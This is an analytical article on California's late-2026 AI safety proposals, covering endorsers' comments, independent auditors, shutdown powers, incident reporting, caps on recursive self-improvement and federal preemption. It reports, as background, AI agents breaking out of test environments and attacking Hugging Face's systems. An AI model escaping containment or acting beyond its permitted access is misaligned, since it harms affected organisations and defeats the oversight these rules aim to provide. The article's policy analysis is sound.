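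Fathom is another of AVERI's donors, and Hadfield, who advised the state on the report, also advises AVERI. The endorsements from AVERI and Freedman are therefore not fully independent, and together they carry less than twice the weight of one. Ties like these are hard to avoid in such a small field, and there are limits to what they prove. Brundage writes that no donor provides a majority of AVERI's money. Hadfield was one of four experts, and a state agency was responsible for the report.

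AVERI also has ties that make it seem unlikely to support a restriction on AI companies just because a Democratic governor proposed it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered it free use of their models, and it needs companies' cooperation for its pilot audits. Its advisers include Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House in 2025.

Brundage is more cautious than AVERI's enthusiastic comment might suggest. In his launch announcement, he warned that demand for audits could grow so fast that auditors would turn out many poor ones to meet unrealistic deadlines. He also wrote that requiring government approval before a company deploys an AI model would "rarely if ever be the right approach". The November report doesn't propose requiring such approval, but a compulsory audit system introduced before there are enough competent auditors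 could produce the bad audits he worried about. Kahn notes that few people have the mix of skills the work requires, and that AI companies often hire them away.

### Bullock, Shooster and Wolfe

Charlie Bullock works for LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank that studies legal questions about advanced AI. It doesn't build models or sell audits. Bullock has a professional interest in seeing the state adopt ideas he agrees with, and he writes that the section on incident reporting is "very close to what I would've recommended". Still, his comment is the closest the statement comes to an independent review. He goes through the proposals one at a time, admits that one surprised him and points out questions that the agency left to the Legislature. He also says what would have disappointed him, which makes his endorsement more informative than one from someone who would have praised almost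 any strong plan.

Jay Shooster's comment contains no such detail. The office identifies him as executive director of Citizen Safe AI but doesn't explain what the organization does. Its name and his comment suggest that it campaigns for AI safety rules, in which case the plan would advance its cause. His claim about Newsom's place in history depends on a large condition, that the governor gets the recommendations "enshrined into law", and Becerra may be the one who does that.

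The office says less about Jason Wolfe than about anyone else on the list, giving neither his job title nor his employer. He appears to be the Jason Wolfe who has worked at OpenAI on its Model Spec, the published document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. If he still works there, he is the only one of the seven employed by a company that the proposals would bind. The state had also just sued OpenAI.

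Wolfe writes that he "personally" strongly supports many of the ideas and plans to do what he can to advocate for them. Employees usually add that word to show they aren't speaking for their company, so his post doesn't indicate OpenAI's position. If he does work there, though, his support is harder to dismiss as self-interest than that of the policy groups, because the rules would make his employer's work slower and more expensive, and supporting them publicly carries some risk for him. He also wouldn't be the only AI company employee to show support, since AVERI's donors include current and former employees of frontier developers, none of them executives.

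Wolfe's comment is also hard to interpret because the office didn't reprint the post he was answering. He supports "many of the ideas in this report including all of the ones Sneha mentions", but the office didn't give Sneha's surname. She is probably Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, which sponsored SB 53 with the Secure AI Project. Without her list, readers can't tell which proposals Wolfe supports or whether he opposes any of the others.

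## Which features the endorsers praised, and what they left open

Independent verification is the most popular part of the plan among the people Newsom's office quoted. All five who name specific proposals praise it, and no other proposal gets more than three mentions. They agree less about what the verifiers should do, and some raise questions that lawmakers would have to settle first.

The table shows which proposals each person or group names in the Governor of California's statement.

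| Speaker | Independent verification | Minimum standards | Emergency powers | Incident reporting | RSI | Which companies are covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullock | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a ban | – |
| AVERI | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes, monitoring | Yes |
| Freedman | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Becerra | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Woodside | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
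| Shooster | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Wolfe | – | – | – | – | – | – |

A dash means only that the speaker didn't mention the proposal, which is weak evidence of opposition in comments this short. Woodside may have mentioned more proposals than the table shows, because the archived copy of his comment is incomplete.

Shooster praises the recommendations as a whole. Wolfe supports every idea on a list by "Sneha" that the office left out. Mowshowitz (2026) confirms that Wolfe works for OpenAI, calling him "OpenAI's Jason Wolfe" in *RTFB*, a commentary on two later California bills.

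### An outside check on the companies

Becerra supports independent verification on the grounds that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety". He argues that people will trust the technology only once someone else has checked it, and he dismisses the companies' assurances as "pinky promises".

SB 53 relies on more trust. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the bargain, which depends on accurate disclosures: companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies verify it. In *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, a short survey on the forum LessWrong, Moses (2026) complains that companies' risk reports consistently underestimate threats and leave out important information, such as AI systems that have gone rogue. If Moses is right, the state is checking claims against evidence that the companies have already filtered.

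The endorsers have different jobs in mind for the verifiers. AVERI wants them to check whether companies comply with standards set by the government. Freedman wants IVOs to "measure and address risk", which is a much bigger job. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model is unusually good at talking employees into handing over their passwords, and no state standard mentions this. An evaluator responsible for checking compliance would pass the model, but one responsible for addressing risk would have to act, perhaps by telling the company to fix the model before releasing it. That would give a private organization considerable power over a company's products, and the state would have to decide what happens when the company refuses.

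Woodside asks for mandatory embedded evaluators. An IVO could check compliance by visiting a lab twice a year, but an embedded evaluator might be in the room when engineers decide to skip a test. Bullock calls the section on IVOs "very good" without saying how much power he would give them.

This support is unsurprising. In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favor of standards for independent evaluators, according to Johnson. The signatories included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. People who wanted stronger rules already largely agreed on the idea, so its mention in all five endorsements is little evidence of how well the agency worked it out.

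### Who would choose and pay the auditors

Bullock names the largest gap in that section, writing that the agency left a couple of key design questions, "like who pays and selects", to the Legislature. He counts this as an encouraging sign but doesn't explain why. He may mean that the agency saw the problem and declined to assume that companies would choose and pay their own auditors, as they usually do now.

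The agency only suggested considering whether officials might assign evaluations, so the idea doesn't undercut Bullock's reading. But the surcharge on audit fees that Lost Coast Outpost reported suggests that the agency expects the companies to pay, whoever chooses the auditor.

Who chooses the auditor matters even when every auditor is honest. Suppose a developer can hire either of two qualified IVOs, a strict one that usually finds ten problems in a model and a lenient one that usually finds two. The developer hires the lenient one because fewer findings mean fewer delays, and its competitors do the same. After a few years the strict IVO runs out of clients and closes. No fee depended on a result, so everyone followed SB 813's rule on payment, but the state still ended up with the most lenient auditors. If officials assigned the audits, the strict IVO would get a share of them.

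Payment can also compromise an auditor in other ways. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) describes how METR, the nonprofit evaluator, investigated the Hugging Face breach. The inquiry used about $400,000 worth of credits for running AI models, supplied free by OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack. METR ran the inquiry with a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

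OpenAI was covering a large cost of an investigation into itself, and an evaluator that relies on such gifts has a reason to stay on good terms with the giver. This doesn't show that METR went easy on OpenAI. The choice of tool is also a worry, because a related model might share the weaknesses the investigators were looking for. An IVO with its own budget could have paid for the credits or used a competitor's model as a check.

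Lawmakers could deal with much of this through a state fund. Each large developer would pay in according to its size, and the state would pay the IVOs at fixed rates. The companies would still bear the cost, but none of them could reward or punish a particular auditor. The auditors would then depend on the state, though, and a governor friendly to the industry could let the fund shrink.

Selection looks like the more urgent of Bullock's two questions, because standards can fall even if no one misbehaves. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the law on registering auditors, has already proposed an answer in AB 1, a bill she introduced on December 7. According to her office's summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the state would assign embedded evaluators to large developers. The summary doesn't cover who would pay them.

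### Standards set by the state

AVERI, Becerra and Woodside all praise minimum standards. AVERI particularly praises combining state standards with independent checks on compliance, which would close the two larger gaps in SB 53.

Woodside praises the state's "authority to create" standards, which suggests that an agency would write them after the bill passes. Becerra wants to put "robust standards" into law, which could mean the same thing or could mean writing the standards into the statute.

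The difference matters because of what GovAI calls an evidence dilemma. Lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious risks. An agency could ease the dilemma by starting with a few well-understood tests and adding others later. Becerra seems to want some of this flexibility too, because he promises to "calibrate further" where the evidence calls for it. He doesn't say whether he would also loosen a rule that turned out to be useless.

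Becerra complains that California's law, SB 53, is the country's first but not yet its strongest. His calls for "full" incident reporting and "real" shutdown authority show where he thinks it falls short. His criticism is fair, but being the strongest in the country is an easy standard to meet while Congress has passed no comparable law. A better test would be whether the new rules would have caught this year's breakouts sooner.

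### Emergency orders and incident reports

Bullock's praise for the shutdown proposal is more informative than most because he had expected the proposal to be useless. He changed his mind because the agency had "very useful things" to offer about how emergency powers should work. He doesn't list them, so his post leaves open who should give a shutdown order and on what evidence.

Woodside goes beyond a kill switch and praises state authority to issue orders in emergencies "and to require corrective action". Suppose an agent has stolen passwords to a hospital's network, and the model behind it also runs the hospital's appointment system. Shutting down the model would stop both the attack and the appointments. A corrective order could instead require the developer to disconnect the agent and help the hospital change its passwords while the rest of the service kept running. Officials would probably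 use this power sooner than a shutdown, since a mistake would do less harm. Becerra mentions only shutdown authority. If a law gave the state only that power, officials would have to choose between doing very little and doing something drastic.

Becerra and Bullock also praise the proposals on incident reporting, but Bullock warns that "a lot depends on leg-text-level details", meaning the exact wording of a bill. For instance, the proposed 48-hour deadline depends on when a company "discovers" an incident. Monitoring software might flag an agent's behavior at 6 p.m. on a Friday, an engineer might read the alert at 9 a.m. on Monday, and the team might confirm a breach at noon on Wednesday. If discovery happens when the software flags the behavior, the report is due on Sunday evening, before anyone has read the alert. If it happens when a person reads the alert, the report is due on Wednesday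 morning. If it happens when the team confirms the breach, the report is due on Friday, almost a week after the alert.

The definition of an incident is just as sensitive. An agent might open a file without permission and do nothing with it. Requiring companies to report every unauthorized action could overwhelm the Office of Emergency Services with trivial reports. But if companies had to report only serious ones, each company would decide what was serious, which is close to the problem the agency set out to fix.

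### Counting research spending as well as revenue

AVERI and Woodside praise changing which companies face the strictest duties, a change the governor left out of his three-point summary of the plan. SB 53 decides this by revenue. AVERI agrees with the agency that a company investing heavily in AI research and development should also count as large, whatever it earns. Woodside praises "fixing scoping in existing state laws", apparently to bring in risky developers that the laws miss.

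AVERI doesn't explain its reasoning, but an example supports its view. Suppose a company spends $2 billion a year on researchers and computing power. It trains a frontier model and uses it only internally, to help design the next one. Its only income is $20 million from consulting. Under SB 53, this company doesn't have to send summaries to the state about the risks from models it uses internally, even though it uses all its models that way. A competitor that spends a tenth as much on research but sells $600 million of chatbot subscriptions does have to send them.

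The argument is strong, because revenue measures how much a company sells, which is a poor guide to how dangerous its unreleased models are. Revenue does have practical advantages, since companies report it in a fairly standard form and it gives a rough idea of whether they can afford to comply. Research spending is easier to dispute. A cloud provider might give a start-up computing time in exchange for shares, or a company might label a training run as product development. A bill would have to specify how to count both.

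Lawmakers moved in the opposite direction while SB 53 was before the Legislature, raising its revenue threshold to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly. Woodside's organization sponsored that law, so he is asking the state to reopen part of a compromise that helped it pass.

Others have proposed regulating companies based partly on whether they do AI research. In January, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises the Legislature on budgets and policy, reviewed a proposed ballot measure to create a California AI Safety Commission. The commission would have regulated companies that do substantial AI research and development in the state and meet certain scale thresholds.

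AB 1 sets the threshold at $100 million a year in spending on frontier AI research and development, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. The company in the example spends twenty times that much. But if spending became the only test, a company with $600 million in revenue and $80 million in research spending would no longer count as large. AVERI's wording avoids this by making research spending an additional way to qualify.

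### "Banning" RSI or the authority to cap it

Bullock writes that he didn't expect to find "by the way we're BANNING RECURSIVE SELF-IMPROVEMENT" on page six, but that he's "here for it". He is jokingly paraphrasing the agency's proposal. In the launch announcement, the Governor uses the milder phrase "authority to cap" and refers to capping "the most dangerous modes", which suggests that regulators could leave routine automation alone. Newsroom America reported a "ban" without the joke, so its readers could easily think California had proposed to outlaw the practice immediately.

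Bullock and the governor may be describing the same rule. A rule that let AI systems run experiments and fix code, but not train a successor without a person's approval, would ban RSI as the announcement defines it. But it would only cap automated research as a whole, since most of that research could continue.

AVERI more modestly asks that IVOs make "monitoring steps toward recursive self-improvement" their first priority. Monitoring doesn't restrict anything by itself, and AVERI doesn't mention a cap, so its comment doesn't endorse one.

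Becerra promises to write into law three of the four features that the governor's office headlined at the launch, but he doesn't mention the fourth, a limit on RSI, and lists incident reporting instead. His statement was only a few sentences to campaign supporters, so the omission may mean little. But a limit on RSI would restrict how companies do their research, so they have more reason to fight it than the other proposals, and a new governor might prefer to start with those. His promise to go further where the evidence requires it leaves him room to add a limit later.

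The governor's office writes in the statement's introduction that leaders support safeguards to "limit the most alarming forms of AI development". Of the seven endorsers quoted, only Bullock clearly welcomes such a limit.

### Freedman on federal power, logistics and cost

Freedman lists more possible objections than any other endorser. He expects legitimate questions about how to turn the report into laws and regulations, debates about state and federal power, and disagreements over "logistics, timing, and costs". He doesn't answer them. He declares that "the time for navel-gazing is over" and raises the objections mainly to argue that they shouldn't delay the work.

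Moses expects any binding safety requirement to meet federal resistance, and notes that the US Justice Department has an AI litigation task force whose targets include California's laws. If a court blocked the audit requirement after IVOs had hired staff, some IVOs might close before an appeal was decided. Freedman would like both the states and the federal government to require IVOs, which would protect them better because they would still have some work if one law were struck down.

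The cost is probably manageable for the largest companies. Suppose an IVO places six evaluators in a lab and charges $500,000 a year for each, or roughly $3 million in total. That is 0.6 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million. For the research company with $20 million in revenue, it is 15 percent of revenue but only 0.15 percent of research spending. Computing could add substantially to the cost, since the credits for METR's single inquiry would raise the $3 million by about 13 percent.

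Logistical problems may be harder to solve with money. Johnson lists the difficulty of auditing general-purpose technology among the problems California faces. A car's brakes have one clear job, which an inspector can test. But a frontier model can write software, answer medical questions and run other programs, and an evaluator who has spent months on one use may have learned very little about the others.

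## Who is missing from the statement, and what critics said

The seven known endorsers include no AI company, trade association, labor union, or civil liberties or consumer group. Newsom's office also quoted no members of Congress, Republican politicians or governors of other states. Their absence from the statement doesn't show whether they welcomed the plan elsewhere, opposed it or kept quiet about it.

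The statement also leaves out some of the plan's likely supporters. The office didn't quote Attorney General Rob Bonta, who had just sued OpenAI over the kind of breakout the plan is meant to prevent, or the four experts who had advised on the November report, two of whom defended it in public.

The short deadline may explain some absences. A policy specialist can write a post in an afternoon, but a union or a large company usually needs more than a day to agree on a public position.

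### Politicians, unions and advocacy groups

In the launch announcement, Governor Newsom credits Jerry McNerney and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan with the two laws on auditors that the plan builds on. Neither legislator appears in the statement, though Bauer-Kahan's bill AB 1 shows that she agrees with part of the plan.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, is also absent from the statement. When Newsom signed that law, Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation", in a comment published by the Governor of California (2025). He made that comment a year before the report came out, so it doesn't show whether he supports the report. It would be surprising if he opposed it, though, since the agency wants to strengthen his law and bring back ideas from his vetoed bill.

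Governors of other states had their own plans to promote. *2028 Democrats like Newsom and Pritzker lean in on AI safety* (Curi, 2026) reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois was publicizing his own AI bill on the day Newsom signed his September order. Pritzker may also run for president in 2028, which would give him little reason to promote Newsom's plan even if he liked it.

Some members of Congress had shown interest in similar powers before the launch. In July, House lawmakers proposed letting US officials order AI companies to shut down dangerous models, and in September a bipartisan group of senators was debating a power to block releases (Rozen, 2026, *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI models*). These members might see California's plan as a model or as a reason for Congress to act first.

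The White House had set out its general position by April, when an official told Axios that the administration was "happy to engage with legislation that is consistent with the framework", meaning its own framework for a national law. The November proposals would be hard to fit into that framework, but the official spoke seven months before they existed.

The most likely opponents in the technology industry are smaller companies, investors and trade associations. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* described venture capitalists and founders at San Francisco's Tech Week in October as "ebullient" about the White House's hands-off approach. In 2025, TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, ran social media ads urging Newsom to veto a bill to make companion chatbots safer for young people. TechNet argued that the bill would harm innovation,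 and Newsom vetoed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State rejects AI safety laws as firms threaten exit* (2025). Trade associations may well fight the new proposals in the same way, but TechNet's ads about the chatbot bill don't establish their position on embedded evaluators.

On September 30, Newsom signed what his office called "first-in-the-nation worker protections" (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). CalMatters reported in September that he had given labor only some of what it demanded. A union that wanted more protection for jobs would find little in the November recommendations, which mostly concern catastrophic risks, but it might welcome the whistleblower protections for contractors and former employees.

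A group missing from the statement may still agree with parts of the report. The Center for Democracy and Technology isn't in the statement, but when its Tess Vartanian spoke to Rubio-Licht about Bonta's lawsuit, she called for rules on how companies test frontier models, mandatory incident reporting and third-party audits, all of which the agency recommends. Vartanian was discussing the lawsuit rather than endorsing the report, and she might still object to a state shutdown order or a cap on recursive self-improvement (RSI).

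### What the AI companies wanted

Anthropic is absent from the statement but commented on the report. Its chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged to see the report move the conversation forward on issues such as independent evaluation, according to Lost Coast Outpost. He appears to be the Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar who helped lead California's 2025 expert report. If so, he was commenting on proposals that partly build on his own work. His comment doesn't commit Anthropic to supporting any particular rule.

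Anthropic had been more specific in a letter to Newsom dated October 15, while the agency was still preparing its recommendations. Stanciuc (2026) describes the company's proposal in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*. Independent evaluators would report risks to the attorney general. If the attorney general saw a near-term risk of catastrophic harm, the state could ask a court to pause the model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it.

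One strength of the proposal is that it would let a court reach models the public has never used, such as those OpenAI was testing when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

The company also wanted evaluators embedded in leading AI companies and paid from a state-run fund that those companies would finance. Charlie Bullock had asked who would pay and select the auditors, and the fund would settle only who pays. Large developers would also publish a risk report at least every six months.

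OpenAI sent its own recommendations on October 20. It supported shutdown controls and embedded evaluators but not court orders to block risky models, according to Stanciuc's summary of Politico's account.

| Issue | November report | Anthropic, October 15 | OpenAI, October 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a dangerous model | The state, in an emergency | A court, at the attorney general's request | Doesn't support court orders |
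| Shutdown controls inside companies | Required | Supports them but prefers narrower steps | Supports them |
| Outside assessment | Required from training onward | Supports embedded evaluators | Supports embedded evaluators |
| Who pays the evaluators | Left to the Legislature | Companies, through a state-run fund | – |

A dash means that Stanciuc reports no position.

The two companies and the agency agree that outsiders should assess frontier models from inside the labs. They disagree mainly about who could overrule a company. OpenAI's rejection of court orders suggests that it would also resist a shutdown order from state officials, which would give it less protection than a court order. But OpenAI made its recommendations four weeks before the report came out, and it has changed its position on California policy before.

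OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. A year later, its spokesperson said that SB 53, if implemented correctly, would be "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). By August 2026, the company wanted California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In September, it changed its position again and, like Anthropic, endorsed both bills on auditors, Curi reported.

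OpenAI has therefore moved toward stricter state rules, though it still often prefers the milder option. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. Anthropic supported the proposal and OpenAI supported a narrower version, according to Curi. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes the companies' disagreement.

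Google has been less supportive of state rules. It opposed SB 1047, as Meta did, and disagreed with Anthropic about the Massachusetts proposal. When Newsom signed an order on state AI contracts in the spring of 2026, Google declined to comment, Axios reported. Anthropic also declined but later welcomed the November report, so a refusal to comment doesn't reliably predict what a company will say next.

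The companies' partial support leads to the opposite objection, that California asks only for what the largest AI companies already accept. Curi wrote in September that the state was largely aligned with the companies it regulates, and that they were already working toward a kill switch. The objection fits the two auditor laws, which are voluntary for AI companies, better than the November recommendations. Those recommendations would give state officials the power to order a shutdown, which neither company had asked for, and to cap RSI.

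### The attorney general's lawsuit

Bonta filed his lawsuit on November 16. He accused OpenAI of putting rapid development ahead of public safety and of failing to secure the environments where it tested its agents. Rubio-Licht also lists allegations that the company ignored chances to prevent the attack on Hugging Face and misled consumers about the safety of its technology.

Bonta claims that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law by engaging in deceptive business practices. Vartanian says such claims usually concern things like false advertising and price-fixing. Bonta's other claim is public nuisance, which makes a company liable for interfering with a right that the public shares. For example, a factory that pollutes a river might interfere with everyone's right to use it. Bonta argues that the public has a similar right to a safe and secure internet.

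OpenAI could respond that its agents attacked one company's systems, which is different from polluting a river. Bonta could answer that many people depend on Hugging Face's platform and that agents capable of breaking into it threaten other sites too. A court would have to decide how far the old doctrine extends.

OpenAI's complaint that the suit singles it out is partly fair, since Anthropic's agents had also broken out of test environments. But similar incidents at other labs wouldn't excuse OpenAI, and a court could still ask whether it had taken reasonable precautions. If every lab has the same problem, that is also a good reason for rules that apply to all of them. OpenAI's defense therefore helps the agency's case for new legislation, even though the company was responding to the lawsuit and not the report.

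Vartanian argues that lawsuits aren't enough whatever the court decides, because waiting until after the damage is "a losing strategy". If Bonta won, companies would have a reason to be more careful, but they would have to work out from the ruling what "careful" meant. Lawmakers would have grounds to write specific rules whether he won or lost, though a defeat would show that existing law has a gap and make the need more urgent.

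### A shutdown order without a judge

The launch announcement's summary of the state's shutdown power doesn't mention a court. The obvious objection is that officials could do serious harm before a judge could correct them. Suppose a model earns its developer $20 million a day, and the state shuts it down because of a report that turns out to be false. If a judge first hears the case ten days later, the developer has lost $200 million, and hospitals and other businesses that built services on the model have lost money too.

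Officials could also misuse the power. A governor might threaten a company that had criticized the administration, or act on weak evidence to look decisive. AI companies have already faced sudden government orders. In June 2026, the Trump administration told Anthropic to immediately restrict foreign access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on national security grounds. The Commerce Department later lifted the order, according to Rozen. This may be one reason Anthropic wants a judge involved, though the company has made similar proposals elsewhere and may think courts would make better decisions.

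The best reply is that some emergencies leave no time for a hearing. An agent that has broken into one network may be in several others within hours. American law already allows officials to act before a hearing in such cases. In 1908, the US Supreme Court ruled that Chicago did not need to hold a hearing before seizing and destroying food it judged spoiled, because the owner could sue afterward.

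A model that serves millions of people is harder to replace than a warehouse of bad poultry, and the developer may never recover its losses. But a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes before hearing from the other side, so Anthropic's proposal would work in many emergencies if officials had evidence ready to show the judge.

Lawmakers could combine the two approaches by letting the state order a shutdown that lapses after 72 hours unless a judge extends it. In the example above, a false report would cost the developer at most $60 million, unless the judge also believed it. The objection is a strong argument for this kind of limit but a weaker one against the power itself, because without that power, a company that refused to stop a dangerous model could keep running it while the lawyers prepared their case.

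In its October letter, Anthropic separately warned that a kill switch for entire models could give officials a "false sense of reassurance". It prefers narrower steps, such as disabling one agent or cutting off one customer. Like the corrective orders Woodside praised, these would leave the rest of the service running.

Narrow steps fail when the fault is in the model itself, because every agent that runs on it may behave the same way. A company would then need to shut down the model. Anthropic accepts this and agrees that every leading AI company should be able to do so quickly. The agency also recommends containment plans, so their positions are fairly close.

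### Fifty sets of rules or one

R Street, a think tank that favors free markets and limited government, had already called for a single national standard in *Newsom Backtracks on AI Rules*, published in the spring of 2026. It argued that companies need predictable rules and can't redesign their models whenever a state legislature changes its mind. It compared the problem to Trump's tariffs, which hurt manufacturers partly because he kept imposing, withdrawing and adjusting them.

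R Street cited a tracker that had counted more than 1,500 AI-related bills in that year's state legislatures. Curi cites the National Conference of State Legislatures, which counted more than 600 bills in 47 states, up 24 percent from the year before. The two counts probably use different definitions. Both make the burden on companies look larger than it is, because many bills never become law and many AI-related bills have little to do with model safety. A bill about deepfakes in elections, for example, does not require companies to test their models for dangerous abilities.

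The rules frontier developers might face are easier to compare. Under the Illinois bill, a third party would report once a year on whether a developer was following its own safety framework. Under the Massachusetts proposal, independent evaluators would assess the models three times a year. In California, assessors would test models throughout training, development and deployment. These rules overlap a great deal and don't contradict each other, and a company that satisfied California's would have done much of the work needed to comply with the other two.

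The cost depends on whether the states accept each other's auditors. If they do, one team could examine a model and send its findings to all three states. If each state accepts only auditors it has approved, a developer might have three teams asking for the same documents. California's lawmakers could reduce this problem without Congress by letting developers use work a qualified auditor did for another state.

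Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want federal rules. When Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic's Jack Clark called federal standards "essential to avoid a patchwork of state regulations" but praised the California law (Axios, *Newsom signs major California AI bill*, 2025). Newsom wrote in his signing message that if Congress adopted standards at least as protective as SB 53, further action would be needed to keep companies from facing duplicate or conflicting requirements.

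Newsom and his critics agree that one good national standard would be better than fifty different ones, but they disagree about how strict it should be and what states may do until it exists. R Street endorses the White House's call for a "minimally burdensome" standard that overrides state laws imposing undue burdens, while Newsom wants a federal minimum that states can exceed. His position is stronger while Congress has passed nothing, because blocking state laws now would leave most of these risks to the companies' own judgment. It would be weaker if Congress adopted serious rules, since developers could then fairly object to meeting a second set from California.

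In December 2025, without waiting for Congress, Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law is unconstitutional or conflicts with existing federal rules.

One likely legal argument against the rules is that California is regulating business nationwide. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2023, when pork producers challenged a California ban on selling meat from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. California has a closer connection to AI than to pork farming, since many of the developers are based there, but a lawsuit could still delay the rules.

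Newsom replied to the order on December 11, 2025, with *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (Governor of California, 2025), a release that accused Trump and his associates of being too busy with "corrupt deals" to protect the public. It also listed Newsom's own record, including the expert report he had commissioned. The accusation doesn't help a company that has to comply with several states' laws, though it may please his supporters. The promise in his SB 53 signing message addresses that company's problem better.

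### The charge of reversal and the 2028 campaign

R Street also accused Newsom of backtracking with his spring order on how the state uses and buys AI. R Street's Mark Dalton said the order included many restrictions from SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed. Dalton saw the order as a response to the Trump administration's AI policy. He argued that if the order's requirements were defensible, they would "be able to withstand legislative deliberations".

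The November recommendations meet Dalton's test better than the spring order did, because they can take effect only if the Legislature debates and passes them. Critics will therefore have a chance to challenge each one.

The charge that Newsom had reversed himself came up again in September, when Kuang reported that the governor's new order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. Newsom's best defense is that the evidence changed, and keeping exactly the same policy would have been harder to justify. When he asked for rules based on evidence in 2024, nobody could point to a series of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems. The launch announcement refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped their testing environments.

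The defense is incomplete because the annual audits in SB 1047 would have started six months before the attack on Hugging Face, and Newsom could have asked for mandatory audits in SB 53 without waiting for an accident.

Other critics thought Newsom was too easy on the industry or was trying to please everyone. He had vetoed the chatbot bill in 2025 after technology companies fought it. In May 2026, the columnist Erika D. Smith wrote in *Newsom Is Trying to Have It Both Ways on AI* that he was "walking a very fine political line" before a probable presidential campaign. The November report, six months later, made his position on frontier models much clearer.

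On the day of its release, journalists connected the report itself with the 2028 election. Politico wrote that Newsom was presenting his plan as a national model "as he prepares for a likely presidential run", in a passage quoted by Political Wire's *Newsom Proposes AI Rules as 'Template' for Washington* (2026). The choice of Washington for the launch and Newsom's attacks on Trump support this reading. He could also take credit for the plan and leave most of the work of passing it to Xavier Becerra.

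AI safety had become a good issue for a Democratic candidate. Kamala Harris, another possible contender, called in September for slower development of advanced AI. Rubio-Licht wrote after the November midterms that voters had largely supported candidates who favored AI safety and opposed data centers. Supporting strict rules for AI companies is therefore less risky for a politician than it was in 2024, though he may lose donations from the industry.

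Still, ambition doesn't explain the whole plan. Newsom signed his first executive order on AI in 2023, and the agency's recommendations include many details too technical for a campaign speech, such as revoking the licenses of auditors who lose their independence. A candidate who only wanted attention could have proposed just the kill switch. His motives matter most for predicting how hard he will push for the plan after he leaves office, but they don't affect whether a 48-hour reporting deadline is a good idea.

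## What happened to the proposals by early December 2026

By December 6, none of the November report's recommendations had become law, and no legislator had introduced a bill to enact them. Newsom had asked lawmakers to pass the legislation within 30 days and had then begun planning an executive order to prepare state agencies for it. Members of Congress had proposed three bills that resemble his plan, though there is little sign that they got their ideas from him.

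### Newsom's 30-day deadline

The people who praised the plan on November 19 did not agree on how soon the state should act. AVERI urged Newsom to call a special session of the Legislature or use his existing powers, according to Newsroom America. Becerra promised to move quickly with the Legislature after taking office in January, but did not commit to a special session or a date.

Newsom chose a timetable closer to AVERI's. In an interview at the Sacramento Press Club on November 23, he said that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, 2026). *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* also reports that the state could order a shutdown only if an AI system posed an imminent danger and its developer was unable or unwilling to contain it.

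Newsom was less ambitious eight days later, at a Politico event in San Francisco on December 1. He said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, and that he now expected the bills to pass in the next few months. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that he still considered a special session ideal but thought Becerra was more likely to call one. Becerra's spokesperson did not immediately respond to Wolffe's questions.

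Newsom didn't name the four lawmakers. Wolffe points to two senators with relevant proposals. Jerry McNerney wants to set safety standards and require evaluations, and Josh Becker wants to control the pace of AI development. McNerney praised the recommendations and committed to introducing legislation. Becker announced his idea on October 20, four weeks before the report came out, so it can't have originated in the report.

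In late October, before Newsom set his deadline, legislators questioned AI company executives at a committee hearing and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). Their call did not necessarily mean they would agree to pass such rules before Christmas.

The AI companies' known positions don't show whether they would have accepted Newsom's request for action within 30 days. OpenAI sent its recommendations in October, and Anthropic welcomed the report when it came out, both before he made that request. In early December, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a general appeal for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future", but they were not responding to Newsom.

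### Why 30 days was unrealistic

Newsom's deadline was December 23. California's two-year legislative session ended on November 30 and the next began on December 7, so for most of the first two weeks after his request, legislators could not have introduced a bill in a regular session with enough time left to pass it.

The state constitution makes the rest of the schedule even harder to meet. In a regular session, neither house can hear or act on a bill until the 31st day after its introduction, unless three-quarters of that house's members vote to waive this rule. For a bill introduced on December 7, that day is January 7, three days after Newsom's term ends.

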